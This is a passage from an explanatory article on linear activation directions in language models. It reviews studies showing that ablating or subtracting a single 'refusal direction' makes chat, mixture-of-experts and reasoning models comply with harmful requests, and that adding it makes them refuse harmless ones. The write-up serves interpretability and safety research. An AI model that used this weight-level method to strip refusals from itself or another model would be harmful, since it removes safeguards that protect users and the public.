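# Single activation directions for refusal, truthfulness and persona in language models

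## What is an activation direction, and how is one read or changed?

A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Each activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and an activation direction is a fixed direction in that space. Researchers have reported that behaviours such as refusing a request, asserting a falsehood and flattering the user each depend largely on how far the activations lie along one or a few such directions. Someone who knows the direction can detect the behaviour from the activations, and can often strengthen or weaken it by moving them along that direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of this kind, for 13 openly available chat models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee,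 Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists work that finds directions for hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), all in the same two models.

The single-direction claim is surprising because these spaces are so large. A fairly small chat model may use 4,096 numbers for each piece of text, and a behaviour could depend on a complicated function of all of them. Refusal seems likely to need such a function, since it depends on what the user wants, whether it would do harm, and whether a fictional frame or a medical purpose changes the matter. If the single-direction claim is right, one weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers largely determines whether the model refuses, though the computation that produces that sum may still be very complicated.

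### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each in a table learned during training. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of "cat", which might be entry 1777 in the vocabulary. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and another step processes each token separately. At the end, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it to the text and starts again.

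Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Apart from a rescaling step, a layer reads the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries, so whatever one layer adds along a direction stays available to later layers until one of them subtracts it. *Talking Heads*, a paper on how layers pass information to each other, traced one such signal in the early model GPT-2 to a subspace of just three dimensions.

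Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole activation space, together with every matrix that acts on it, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect a single entry of the vector, such as entry 17, to represent anything in particular, which is why people look for directions.

### Concepts as directions

The idea that concepts correspond to directions predates chat models and comes from word vectors, which assign each word a single list of numbers. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that subtracting the vector for "Man" from the one for "King" and adding the one for "Woman" gives a result closest to the vector for "Queen". This suggested that roughly the same vector separates male words from their female counterparts. However, Lee and colleagues note that one popular set of word vectors scored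 75% on an early collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) found the standard test flawed, but also found that several kinds of word vector do encode such regularities.

A word vector is the same in every sentence, so it cannot represent a property such as truth. For example, the vector for "flat" cannot encode that "The world is flat" is false. Activations inside a model depend on the surrounding text, so a direction can represent a property of a whole statement or conversation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares directions to sliders that the input sets, with each activation having a position along thousands of them at once.

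The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to activations. Its strong version holds that all the features a network uses are directions, and its weak version holds that some are. The strong version is almost certainly false. Lee and colleagues cite, among other counterexamples, models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend tying every such claim to a particular model, layer, feature and set of examples.

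The choice of feature can greatly affect how accurately it is read. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, researchers first tried to read linearly whether each square held a black or white disc, and reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When they looked for "my disc" and "your disc" in the same network, accuracy rose to 99%.

### Finding a direction

The difference in means is the simpler of the two usual methods for finding a direction. A researcher collects examples that show a concept and examples that show its opposite, runs the model on all of them, and records the activation at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then subtracts the average activation of the second group from that of the first, which gives a vector that points from the second average to the first. Dividing this vector by its length gives a unit direction, *r*.

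The alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries. Training adjusts the weights until the scores separate the two groups, and the weights, scaled to length one, give a direction. This direction can differ from the one given by the difference in means, which depends only on the two averages, because the probe's weights also depend on how the examples scatter around those averages.

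Different methods find similar directions for sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to find a direction from negative to positive sentiment in GPT-2, based on adjectives in made-up film reviews. The difference in means and the probe gave almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 would be identical). The least similar pair of directions had a similarity of 0.73.

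Both methods need labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to approximate each activation as closely as possible with a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a latent, and people infer what it represents from the text on which it is active. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, used an SAE with 131,072 latents to study informal tone in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google. They compared the same words in literal and slang use (a fire in London, a film that was "straight fire"), so that vocabulary alone could not distinguish the two. No single latent reliably detected slang. When one of the best was active, the use was slang 97% of the time, but it was active on only 24% of the slang. Steering with a small group of latents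 common to English, Hebrew and Russian did change the formality of the model's output, even in six languages that had not been used to find the latents.

### Reading, steering and ablation

Suppose a model represents each token with only two numbers, and we want the direction for formal tone. The average activation is (4, 5) for formal texts and (1, 1) for informal texts. The difference in means is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit direction *r* = (0.6, 0.8).

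We read an activation *x* by multiplying each of its entries by the matching entry of *r* and adding the results. The sum, *r·x*, is the projection of *x* onto *r*. For *x* = (5, 5), it is 3 + 4 = 7. The formal average has a projection of 6.4 and the informal average 1.4, so we set the threshold at their midpoint, 3.9. The text counts as formal because 7 is above the threshold.

Researchers often use the AUROC to summarise how well such scores sort examples. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If three formal texts score 7, 6 and 3, and three informal ones score 4, 2 and 1, then eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The measure is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can miss some failures. If every score rises by the same amount on new material,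 the AUROC stays the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold may start to flag negative examples by mistake.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x' = x + a·r

With *a* = −5, the activation (5, 5) becomes (2, 1), which scores 2, on the informal side. Because *r* has length one, the score changes by exactly *a*, and the part of the activation perpendicular to *r* stays the same. The effect on behaviour tends to grow with the size of *a*, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that nobody has properly established how far one can push the activation. Braun reviews evidence that strong steering degrades the text, and that on some prompts even moderate steering does nothing or has the opposite of the intended effect. In his own experiments, steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were well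 separated along the direction.

Ablation removes the component along the direction altogether:

x' = x − (r·x)r

For (5, 5), ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new score is 0, as it would be for any other activation after ablation. Steering shifts the scores of all texts by the same amount and so preserves the differences between them, whereas ablation removes those differences. A score of 0 is below the informal average of 1.4, so it is not neutral here.

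### From correlation to mediation

An accurate probe shows that a weighted sum can pick out the information, but not that the model uses it. The formal texts may have been longer than the informal ones, in which case the direction may track length. Or the model may register formality as a by-product that no later layer uses. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and only an intervention gives evidence of use. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of trait directions in economic games, accordingly measures the projection onto a direction separately from the model's behavior under steering, such as how many dollars it gives away.

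A direction can be good for reading a feature but less effective for changing the model's output. In the sentiment study by Tigges and colleagues, the probe's direction was the best of the five at sorting words in GPT-2, with 89% accuracy on the most extreme scores. The researchers then swapped the component along each direction between positive and negative reviews in a larger model, Pythia-1.4b. Swapping along the probe's direction reversed the model's verdict in 17% of cases, compared with 54% for a direction trained specifically to change the output and 0.6% for a random direction. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different models, but it is a reason not to choose a direction for changing output by how well it reads a feature.

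A direction *mediates* a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour and removing it suppresses the behaviour. The term comes from causal analysis, where a mediator is the variable through which a cause has its effect. Arditi and colleagues report that adding their refusal direction led models to refuse harmless requests, and that removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

The two-number model shows why researchers need to test both adding and removing a direction. Suppose its later layers produce formal text whenever the score along *r* exceeds 3.9, and a researcher has wrongly chosen the horizontal axis, (1, 0), as the direction. Adding five units of it to the informal average gives (6, 1), which scores 4.4, so the text is formal and the choice seems correct. But removing it from the formal average, (4, 5), leaves (0, 5), which scores 4.0, so the text is still formal. Removal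 alone would also be a poor test, because removing something the model needs for general competence would suppress refusals along with everything else. Experimenters therefore also check that unrelated abilities survive.

A direction that passes both halves of the test is enough to control the behaviour, but other directions may control it too. Braun trained steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, using a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 and 36 sets of questions. The vectors pointed in distinctly different directions but worked about equally well. A direction that works may also capture only part of the concept. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the sentiment direction has a causal role. It then sets that shared direction aside and looks in what remains for further structure that varies with how a text uses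 sentiment. "The refusal direction" is therefore a loose name for the direction that a particular method found.

### When are two directions alike?

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two directions align. For unit directions *r* and *s*, it equals *r·s*, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Steering by one unit along *s* changes the score along *r* by that same value.

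Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine that would be small in a plane, where the typical size is about 0.7, can be large there. If we rotate the space until the first direction is (1, 0, 0, …), the cosine is the first entry of the second direction. The squares of that direction's *d* entries add up to 1, and no entry of a random direction tends to be larger than the others, so each square averages 1/*d*. The cosine therefore has a typical size of 1/√*d* and is equally likely to be positive or negative. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates a typical size of 0.051 for 384 dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions it is 1/64, or about 0.016. According to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), more than 99.7% of random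 pairs have cosines within three times the typical size, which for 4,096 dimensions means between −0.047 and 0.047.

By that standard, a cosine of 0.3 is large, about nineteen times the chance level. But two vectors with that cosine are still different directions, because a step along one moves the score along the other by only 0.3 of a step. Related steering vectors can be much closer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 between three vectors in one model, each derived from a different kind of hint added to the prompt.

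The chance level assumes that directions are spread evenly over the space, but activations are not. They may share a large common component, which makes the raw activations of even unrelated texts similar. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) therefore gives the average cosine between random pairs both before and after subtracting a common centre. A difference in means is less affected by this, because the subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common. However, flawed examples can still distort it. If the positive examples for two unrelated concepts both happen to be longer than the negative ones, length alone will give the two directions a cosine well above 0.016.

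## Does one direction control whether a model refuses?

In the open chat models of 2023 and early 2024, one direction largely controlled refusal. Arditi and colleagues found one in each of the 13 models they tested, and other researchers have since repeated the result in newer models and in more than a dozen languages. The result is less clear-cut in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A direction taken from a language in which the model rarely refuses also works poorly.

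### The experiment

The 13 models came from five families: Qwen (four sizes), Yi (two), Gemma (two), Llama 2 (three) and Llama 3 (two). They ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Gemma and the Llama models learned to refuse through preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the replies that people rate more highly, while Qwen and Yi learned through ordinary fine-tuning. The result holds in both groups, so it is unlikely to be specific to one training method.

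Arditi and colleagues compared 128 harmful instructions from four public test sets with 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. They recorded activations at the few tokens that separate the user's instruction from the model's reply. A model that doesn't reason in writing has to start its reply right after these tokens, with "Sorry" or "Sure", so whatever it uses to decide whether to refuse should be available there. They then computed a difference in means for each of these tokens at each layer. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens, for example, yields 160 candidate directions.

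The researchers used 32 further instructions of each kind to measure how well each candidate direction suppressed refusal when they removed it, how well it induced refusal when they added it, and how little it changed the model otherwise. They kept the best candidate for each model and used it in both tests of mediation.

To test removing the direction, they gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public test set. The models refused nearly all of them at first, but after the direction was ablated, they refused far fewer and wrote unsafe replies instead. Llama 3 8B, for instance, declined to write a defamatory article about a US president before ablation but wrote one afterward. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, report a success rate of over 75% for the original experiments.

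Arditi and colleagues also tested adding the direction, using 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The models normally answer these instructions, but they refused them with the direction added. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B normally listed things like flexibility and reduced back pain. With the direction added, it declined to discuss the benefits of yoga because it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

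Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on exam questions, school science and arithmetic word problems changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and some rose. But the same models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this test overlaps with refusal, because it includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. They used several measures of coherence because they consider each one flawed in some way.

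### Two scores for refusal

Refusals are hard to count automatically, so Arditi and colleagues used two scores. The refusal score counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". For the safety score, a separate model, Llama Guard 2, classifies each reply as safe or unsafe.

The phrase list misses refusals in unusual wording. It also counts gibberish as a non-refusal, so an intervention that broke the model would look like a success. The safety classifier may label a reply safe whether the model refused, changed the subject or produced nonsense. The removal test is therefore convincing only if the refusal and safety scores both fall, since a broken model would stop apologising but would not start writing harmful content. The safety score helps little in the addition test, because a reply to a question about yoga is safe whether or not the model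 refuses.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, checked phrase matching and a classifier from the Llama Guard family against human labels for 50 replies from a reasoning model. Phrase matching correctly identified every reply that complied but only 36% of the refusals, so it would greatly overstate how often an intervention had overcome refusal in that model. The classifier correctly identified 88% of the compliant replies and 84% of the refusals. Phrase matching was probably more accurate for the chat models of 2023, which refused in more formulaic language, but its errors here are a reason to distrust later results that rest on it alone.

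### What the design establishes

The experiment shows that each of these models has at least one direction that passes both parts of the mediation test. Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof and say that their method for extracting the direction is probably not the best.

Each model has its own refusal direction. The models' activation spaces have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions, so Gemma 7B and Llama 3 70B, for example, cannot share one. But the same method works in all 13 models.

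When the best of 160 candidate directions is kept, some of its apparent strength on the validation examples will be luck. The final tests used new requests, so that luck cannot explain a large effect there. But the result applies only to the best candidate, not to a typical difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions. It also doesn't show that the chosen direction is the only one that works. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), for example, derives a separate direction for each set of requests it studies.

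The choice of examples also limits the result. Most of the harmful requests were blatant, like the one for defamation, and most of the harmless ones were mundane, like the one about yoga. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about requests whose harmfulness depends on who is asking and why. Because the models refused almost everything in one group and almost nothing in the other, it also cannot show whether the direction represents refusal itself or something that normally leads to refusal. The yoga reply is consistent with both, since the model refused but also claimed that yoga was dangerous. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and later researchers have tried to test whether it represents one of these or refusal itself.

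Finally, the models are old. The newest family in the study, Llama 3, came out in 2024. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to larger, proprietary or later models, so the replications are important for judging how widely the findings apply.

### Other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the harmful and harmless instructions into 13 languages besides English. They first measured how often models complied with 572 harmful requests in each language. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B complied less often, with 0.4% in English, 7.9% in Korean and 56.6% in Yoruba.

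Removing the English direction while the models answered in other languages raised compliance substantially in every language and every model, including models from the Qwen2.5 and Yi families. Removing a German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, pushing compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to around 90% or higher in nearly all languages. Adding a direction lowered compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B complied with no harmful requests in most languages, though in Yoruba the rate only fell from 58% to 28%.

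A direction derived from Thai instructions controls refusals in German, which is strong evidence that the direction does not merely track English wording. Wang and colleagues also found that the directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

A shared direction doesn't by itself explain why the models refuse so much less in some languages. Wang and colleagues argue that harmful and harmless requests lie closer together in the activations for languages other than English, so a harmful request produces a weaker refusal signal. They measured this with the silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when two groups form tight, well-separated clusters. In Llama 3.1 8B the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German, as the argument predicts. However, poor separation can't be the whole explanation, because the score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German, yet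 the model refused nearly all harmful requests in German and very few in Yoruba.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, offer a more specific account, based on 18 languages and three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B). They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure and length, so that probes could not rely on length. Linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests well (AUROC of at least 0.85), except in the languages with the least training data, such as Yoruba and Zulu. Yet in several of the languages where the probes worked well, the models often complied with harmful requests. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models represented the harm, but that their activations did not lie far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. Probes alone cannot confirm this account, which still needs support from interventions,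 but it would explain how a model can have a working refusal direction and still fail to refuse.

Yoruba was the only language in Wang and colleagues' study in which the models mostly failed to refuse. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

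| Language | No intervention | English direction removed | English direction added | Language's own direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | – | 99.8 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 1 | 95.5 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 41 | 72.2 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 43 | 92.0 |

The English direction worked in every language, although adding it restored only some refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. The Belarusian direction also worked well, and removing it raised compliance in English to 93%. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had much weaker effects. Removing the Tajik direction made no difference in Tajik, and removing the Bashkir direction reduced compliance in Bashkir.

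One would expect this from the method, because in a language where the model answers nine out of ten harmful requests, it mostly responds to harmful and harmless instructions alike by answering, so the direction computed from their difference need not have much to do with refusal. Ivanova concludes that directions from such languages do not reliably change refusal in any language. Her own figures are slightly more favorable, since removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33% in English and from 24.7% to 72% in Belarusian. The study covers one model and relies on machine translation, which Ivanova could check only through her knowledge of related languages, so I would not rely heavily on the exact numbers.

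### Mixture-of-experts models

All 13 original models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts, and the layer adds up their outputs. Two tokens in the same sentence can pass through different parts of the model, so it was not obvious that a single direction would still control refusal.

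Marbut and colleagues found that one direction largely controls whether a model refuses. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B on 100 harmful requests and used GPT-4o to judge the replies, with a separate category for incoherent or irrelevant ones. This avoids some of the problems with phrase matching. Subtracting the refusal direction raised harmful compliance from 10% to 94% in GPT-OSS, from 46% to 92% in Mixtral and from 64% to 90% in OLMoE. The OLMoE result is weak evidence because the model already complied with 64% of the requests, which left little refusal to suppress.

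With standing instructions to behave safely, GPT-OSS and Mixtral refused almost everything, but subtracting the direction still raised compliance to between 66% and 83%. Marbut and colleagues tried to suppress refusal but not to induce it, so their results cover only half of the mediation test.

They also looked for the source of the refusal signal. A direction computed from the output of one well-chosen expert achieved 78% of the full effect on average. When they restricted the search to experts at the place where the full direction worked best, the figure fell to 54%. Experts that harmful requests reached unusually often mostly gave no better directions than experts chosen at random, except in GPT-OSS. So the refusal signal in these models is spread unevenly over many components. One direction in the residual stream can still control most of the behaviour because every component adds its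 output to that stream, and a direction can combine small contributions from all of them.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often many sentences long, before its final reply, so the decision whether to refuse can come well after the user's request. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, using Qwen3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs).

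The experiment used 1,946 requests, including borderline ones, and had each of four models write five chains of thought per request and five replies per chain. Replies varied much less when the chain was fixed than when it changed, which would not happen if the models had decided before they started reasoning. In GPT-OSS, the chain almost determined the outcome. In the version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama 8B, the first sentence alone sometimes did so. For one request, two opening sentences had nearly the same meaning, but one led to full compliance in almost all continuations and the other led to refusal in every one.

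Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for a refusal direction by contrasting requests that a model consistently refused with requests that it consistently answered. This is better than comparing harmful with harmless requests because it groups requests by what the model does. Removing the direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in the older chat models. It also typically reduced performance on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of its original level, which makes removal a less clean test of refusal in these models.

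Yang and colleagues tested how the activations and the written reasoning each affect refusal. They used the same Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1 and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. When they steered the model away from refusal but kept its original chain of thought, it complied with at most 39% of the requests using a direction extracted at the end of the user's instruction, and at most 43% using one extracted at the end of the reasoning. When they deleted the chain of thought, steering with the direction from the instruction produced 70% compliance, so the original reasoning had been helping to maintain the refusals. When they let the model write new reasoning under steering, compliance reached 94%. They then turned off the steering but kept the new reasoning, and the model still complied with 48% of the requests.

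Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal in this model depends on both its activations and its written reasoning. I think they are right about the mechanism, but their finding differs less from the 2024 result than their title suggests. Arditi and colleagues let their models generate everything freely after the intervention, and the closest match here is the condition that gave 94%. So one direction still controlled most refusals, partly by changing the model's written reasoning.

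That 94% is harder to reconcile with the less reliable results that Yamaguchi and colleagues got for the same model. Different interventions may explain the gap. Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated the direction, which sets the component along it to zero, whereas Yang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of it, which can push activations well past zero towards the harmless side. The two studies of GPT-OSS 20B differ in the same way, and Marbut and colleagues, who subtracted the direction, also reached 94%. This explanation is still a guess, because the studies also used different requests and judges. Neither 94% figure measures whether the steered models could still reason properly, which is where Yamaguchi and colleagues found the most damage.

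## Is refusal one direction or many?

Arditi and colleagues found one direction that controls refusal. Later studies report eleven directions, cones of directions, or one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. These findings conflict less than they seem, because the studies test different claims. A direction *suffices* if moving activations along it is enough to make a model refuse. It is *necessary* if the model cannot refuse once the direction is gone. It is *unique* if no other direction has the same effect. It *explains the mechanism* if the model's own computation uses the score along that direction to determine whether it refuses. There is good evidence that one direction suffices. Necessity holds mainly for harmful requests, and most of the evidence is against uniqueness and a mechanism with only one direction.

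### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of requests. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four contain requests that a model can't properly answer: incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities (such as transcribing audio), and requests that treat the model as a person. The remaining category comes from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, like how to annihilate bed bugs.

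Each category's direction was the difference between the mean activations for 32 requests of that kind and 32 harmless ones, measured just before the reply in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest. The safety directions were more similar to each other than to the directions for unanswerable requests.

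Sampling noise explains little of these differences. When Joad and colleagues drew a fresh sample of requests from the same category, the new direction had an average cosine of 0.97 to 0.99 with the old one. It is harder to say how much the directions have in common, because the cosine expected by chance depends on how activations spread over the space. If they spread evenly over the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.017, and 0.5 would be about thirty times that. But Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that in four other models, activations near the start of a reply vary mostly along 8 to 15 directions. In 15 dimensions, the typical chance cosine is 1/√15, or 0.26. For random directions that matched the actual spread of activations, the 95th percentile of chance cosines was between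 0.41 and 0.51 in three of those models. If Gemma is similar, many of the cosines between its categories are close to what chance would produce.

The method alone can also produce such cosines. Ten of the 11 directions start from the average of the same pool of harmless requests and point to different category averages. If two category averages and the harmless average were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions would meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5 even if the categories had nothing in common. The cosines therefore show that the directions differ, but only interventions can show whether they cause refusal in the same way.

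### Adding and removing the directions

Joad and colleagues steered each model along each direction and tested it on 100 requests it should refuse and 100 it should answer. They chose the requests so that the model got half of each group wrong without steering. Under strong steering along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The other models mostly behaved the same way, but the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and practically none in Qwen.

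Any direction that induces refusal will make a model refuse everything at high enough strength, so intermediate strengths are more informative. At one strength, the direction for crimes made Gemma refuse 98% of the requests it should refuse and 66% of those it should answer. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person gave 100% and 66%, but needed twice the strength. This supports the view of Joad and colleagues that the directions all control refusal in the same way, although some do so less efficiently. The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparison, since the rates at the lowest strengths do not fit a starting point of 50%.

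Removal gave less uniform results. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety requests, Gemma stopped refusing requests for hate speech, help with crimes and inappropriate content, but it still declined 34% to 45% of the unanswerable requests, depending on the category. Llama and Qwen declined 11% to 49%, with the lowest rate for incomplete requests. Their results are harder to interpret because the test used requests that Gemma refuses, and Llama and Qwen may never have refused some of them.

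The refusals that remained in Gemma after the intervention show that the safety direction is not necessary for every kind of refusal. But more than half of the refusals of unanswerable requests did disappear, so the direction matters for those too. Some of the rest are refusals only in a loose sense, because the model was sensibly asking for missing information. For example, when a user asked where to take a friend for dinner and the model asked what food the friend liked, the automatic classifier counted the reply as a refusal. Human annotators disagreed about such cases.

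The effect of removing a direction also depends heavily on the examples used to find it. In another test on Gemma, removing the direction for any one category, including the main safety category, eliminated at most 14% of refusals across all categories. Removing a direction found from a different selection of requests in the same safety dataset eliminated 76%.

A simple example shows why adding a direction can succeed where removing it fails. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component of its activation along some direction *w* exceeds 4. A large enough step along any direction with a positive cosine with *w* will cause refusal, though a lower cosine requires a larger step. Now take two perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to *w*. Each has a cosine of 0.71 with *w*, so each induces refusal with a step 1.4 times as long as the one needed along *w*.

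If an activation lies along *w* and scores 10, ablating one of these directions removes only a fraction *c*² of the score, which here is half. The remaining 5 is still above the threshold, so the model still refuses. Adding any of many directions can therefore cause refusal even if refusal depends on only one, and ablating most of them may not prevent it.

### What makes the refusals different

The steering direction affected the reasons the model gave for refusing. Joad and colleagues asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady. When steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma replied that an AI isn't capable of stealing. When steered with a safety direction, it replied that stealing was illegal and immoral. A language model then classified 25 refusals for each direction. All of Gemma's refusals cited its limitations for the first direction, and nearly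 all cited harm or ethics for most of the safety directions. The effect was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where even the first direction mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

The categories also differ in subject matter, so the directions might reflect topics rather than reasons for refusing. To check this, the researchers had a language model rewrite the requests used to compute a direction, keeping their topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. They then recomputed the direction and steered Gemma with it. Rewriting safety requests as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited its limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites shifted the reasons as intended, but by only 4 to 7 replies, and two had no such effect. The first result is good evidence that a direction can represent a reason for refusing as well as a topic, but the other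 effects are too small to add much.

Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to look for what the directions share. They ranked latents by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. The average direction of the ten highest-ranked latents also induced refusal, while random latents had much weaker effects. In one layer of Gemma, any two categories shared between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 latents. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a shared core of latents plus specialised ones that shape its wording, such as those active on requests for harassment or for audio translation.

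This fits the steering results, but a list of 1,000 latents may include many that have little to do with refusal, which would inflate the overlap. The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4 labeled one latent as responding to requests for harmful public messages based on one set of examples, and to requests for unsupported media based on another.

### Concept cones

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports several directions that each mediate refusal, and groups them into "concept cones". A cone contains every direction that can be made by adding a few basis directions with non-negative weights. If the basis directions are *u* and *v*, the cone includes *u* + *v* and 3*u* + *v* but not *u* − *v*, which a subspace would include. This restriction suits refusal because subtracting *u* pushes the model towards complying.

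A single mechanism can produce a cone. If *u* and *v* both have positive cosines with the direction *w* in the simple model above, then so does every direction in their cone. A model that uses only the component along *w* would therefore respond to steering along any direction in that cone.

Perpendicular directions can be part of the same mechanism. Suppose an activation has two entries, a layer adds twice the first entry to the second, and the model refuses if the second entry is then above 4. The activation (1, 1) becomes (1, 3), so the model complies. If we add 2 to the first entry before the layer, (3, 1) becomes (3, 7), and the model refuses. If we then set the first entry of (3, 1) to zero, the layer leaves (0, 1) unchanged, and the model complies. The first axis therefore mediates refusal, and so does the second, since the decision depends on the second entry. The axes are perpendicular,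 but they are two stages of the same process, and intervening on the first changes the value along the second.

Wollschläger and colleagues introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, under which intervening on one direction must leave the other unaffected in later layers as well. They report several refusal directions that meet it, which is much stronger evidence against a single mechanism than low cosine similarity between directions. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports that in larger Qwen3 models one direction was no longer enough to control refusal, although only the first direction reliably induced it.

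### How many dimensions does control require?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tried to count the directions needed. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who compared refusal across languages.) They score an intervention by the share of replies that change as intended and remain coherent. Let *S*(*k*) be this score for a subspace of *k* dimensions. A behaviour has steering dimensionality *t* if the score improves, or at least does not fall, up to *t* and then levels off:

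S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

Both conditions must hold for adding directions and for ablating them. For example, a behaviour is one-dimensional if adding one direction induces it, ablating that direction suppresses it, and further directions barely strengthen either effect.

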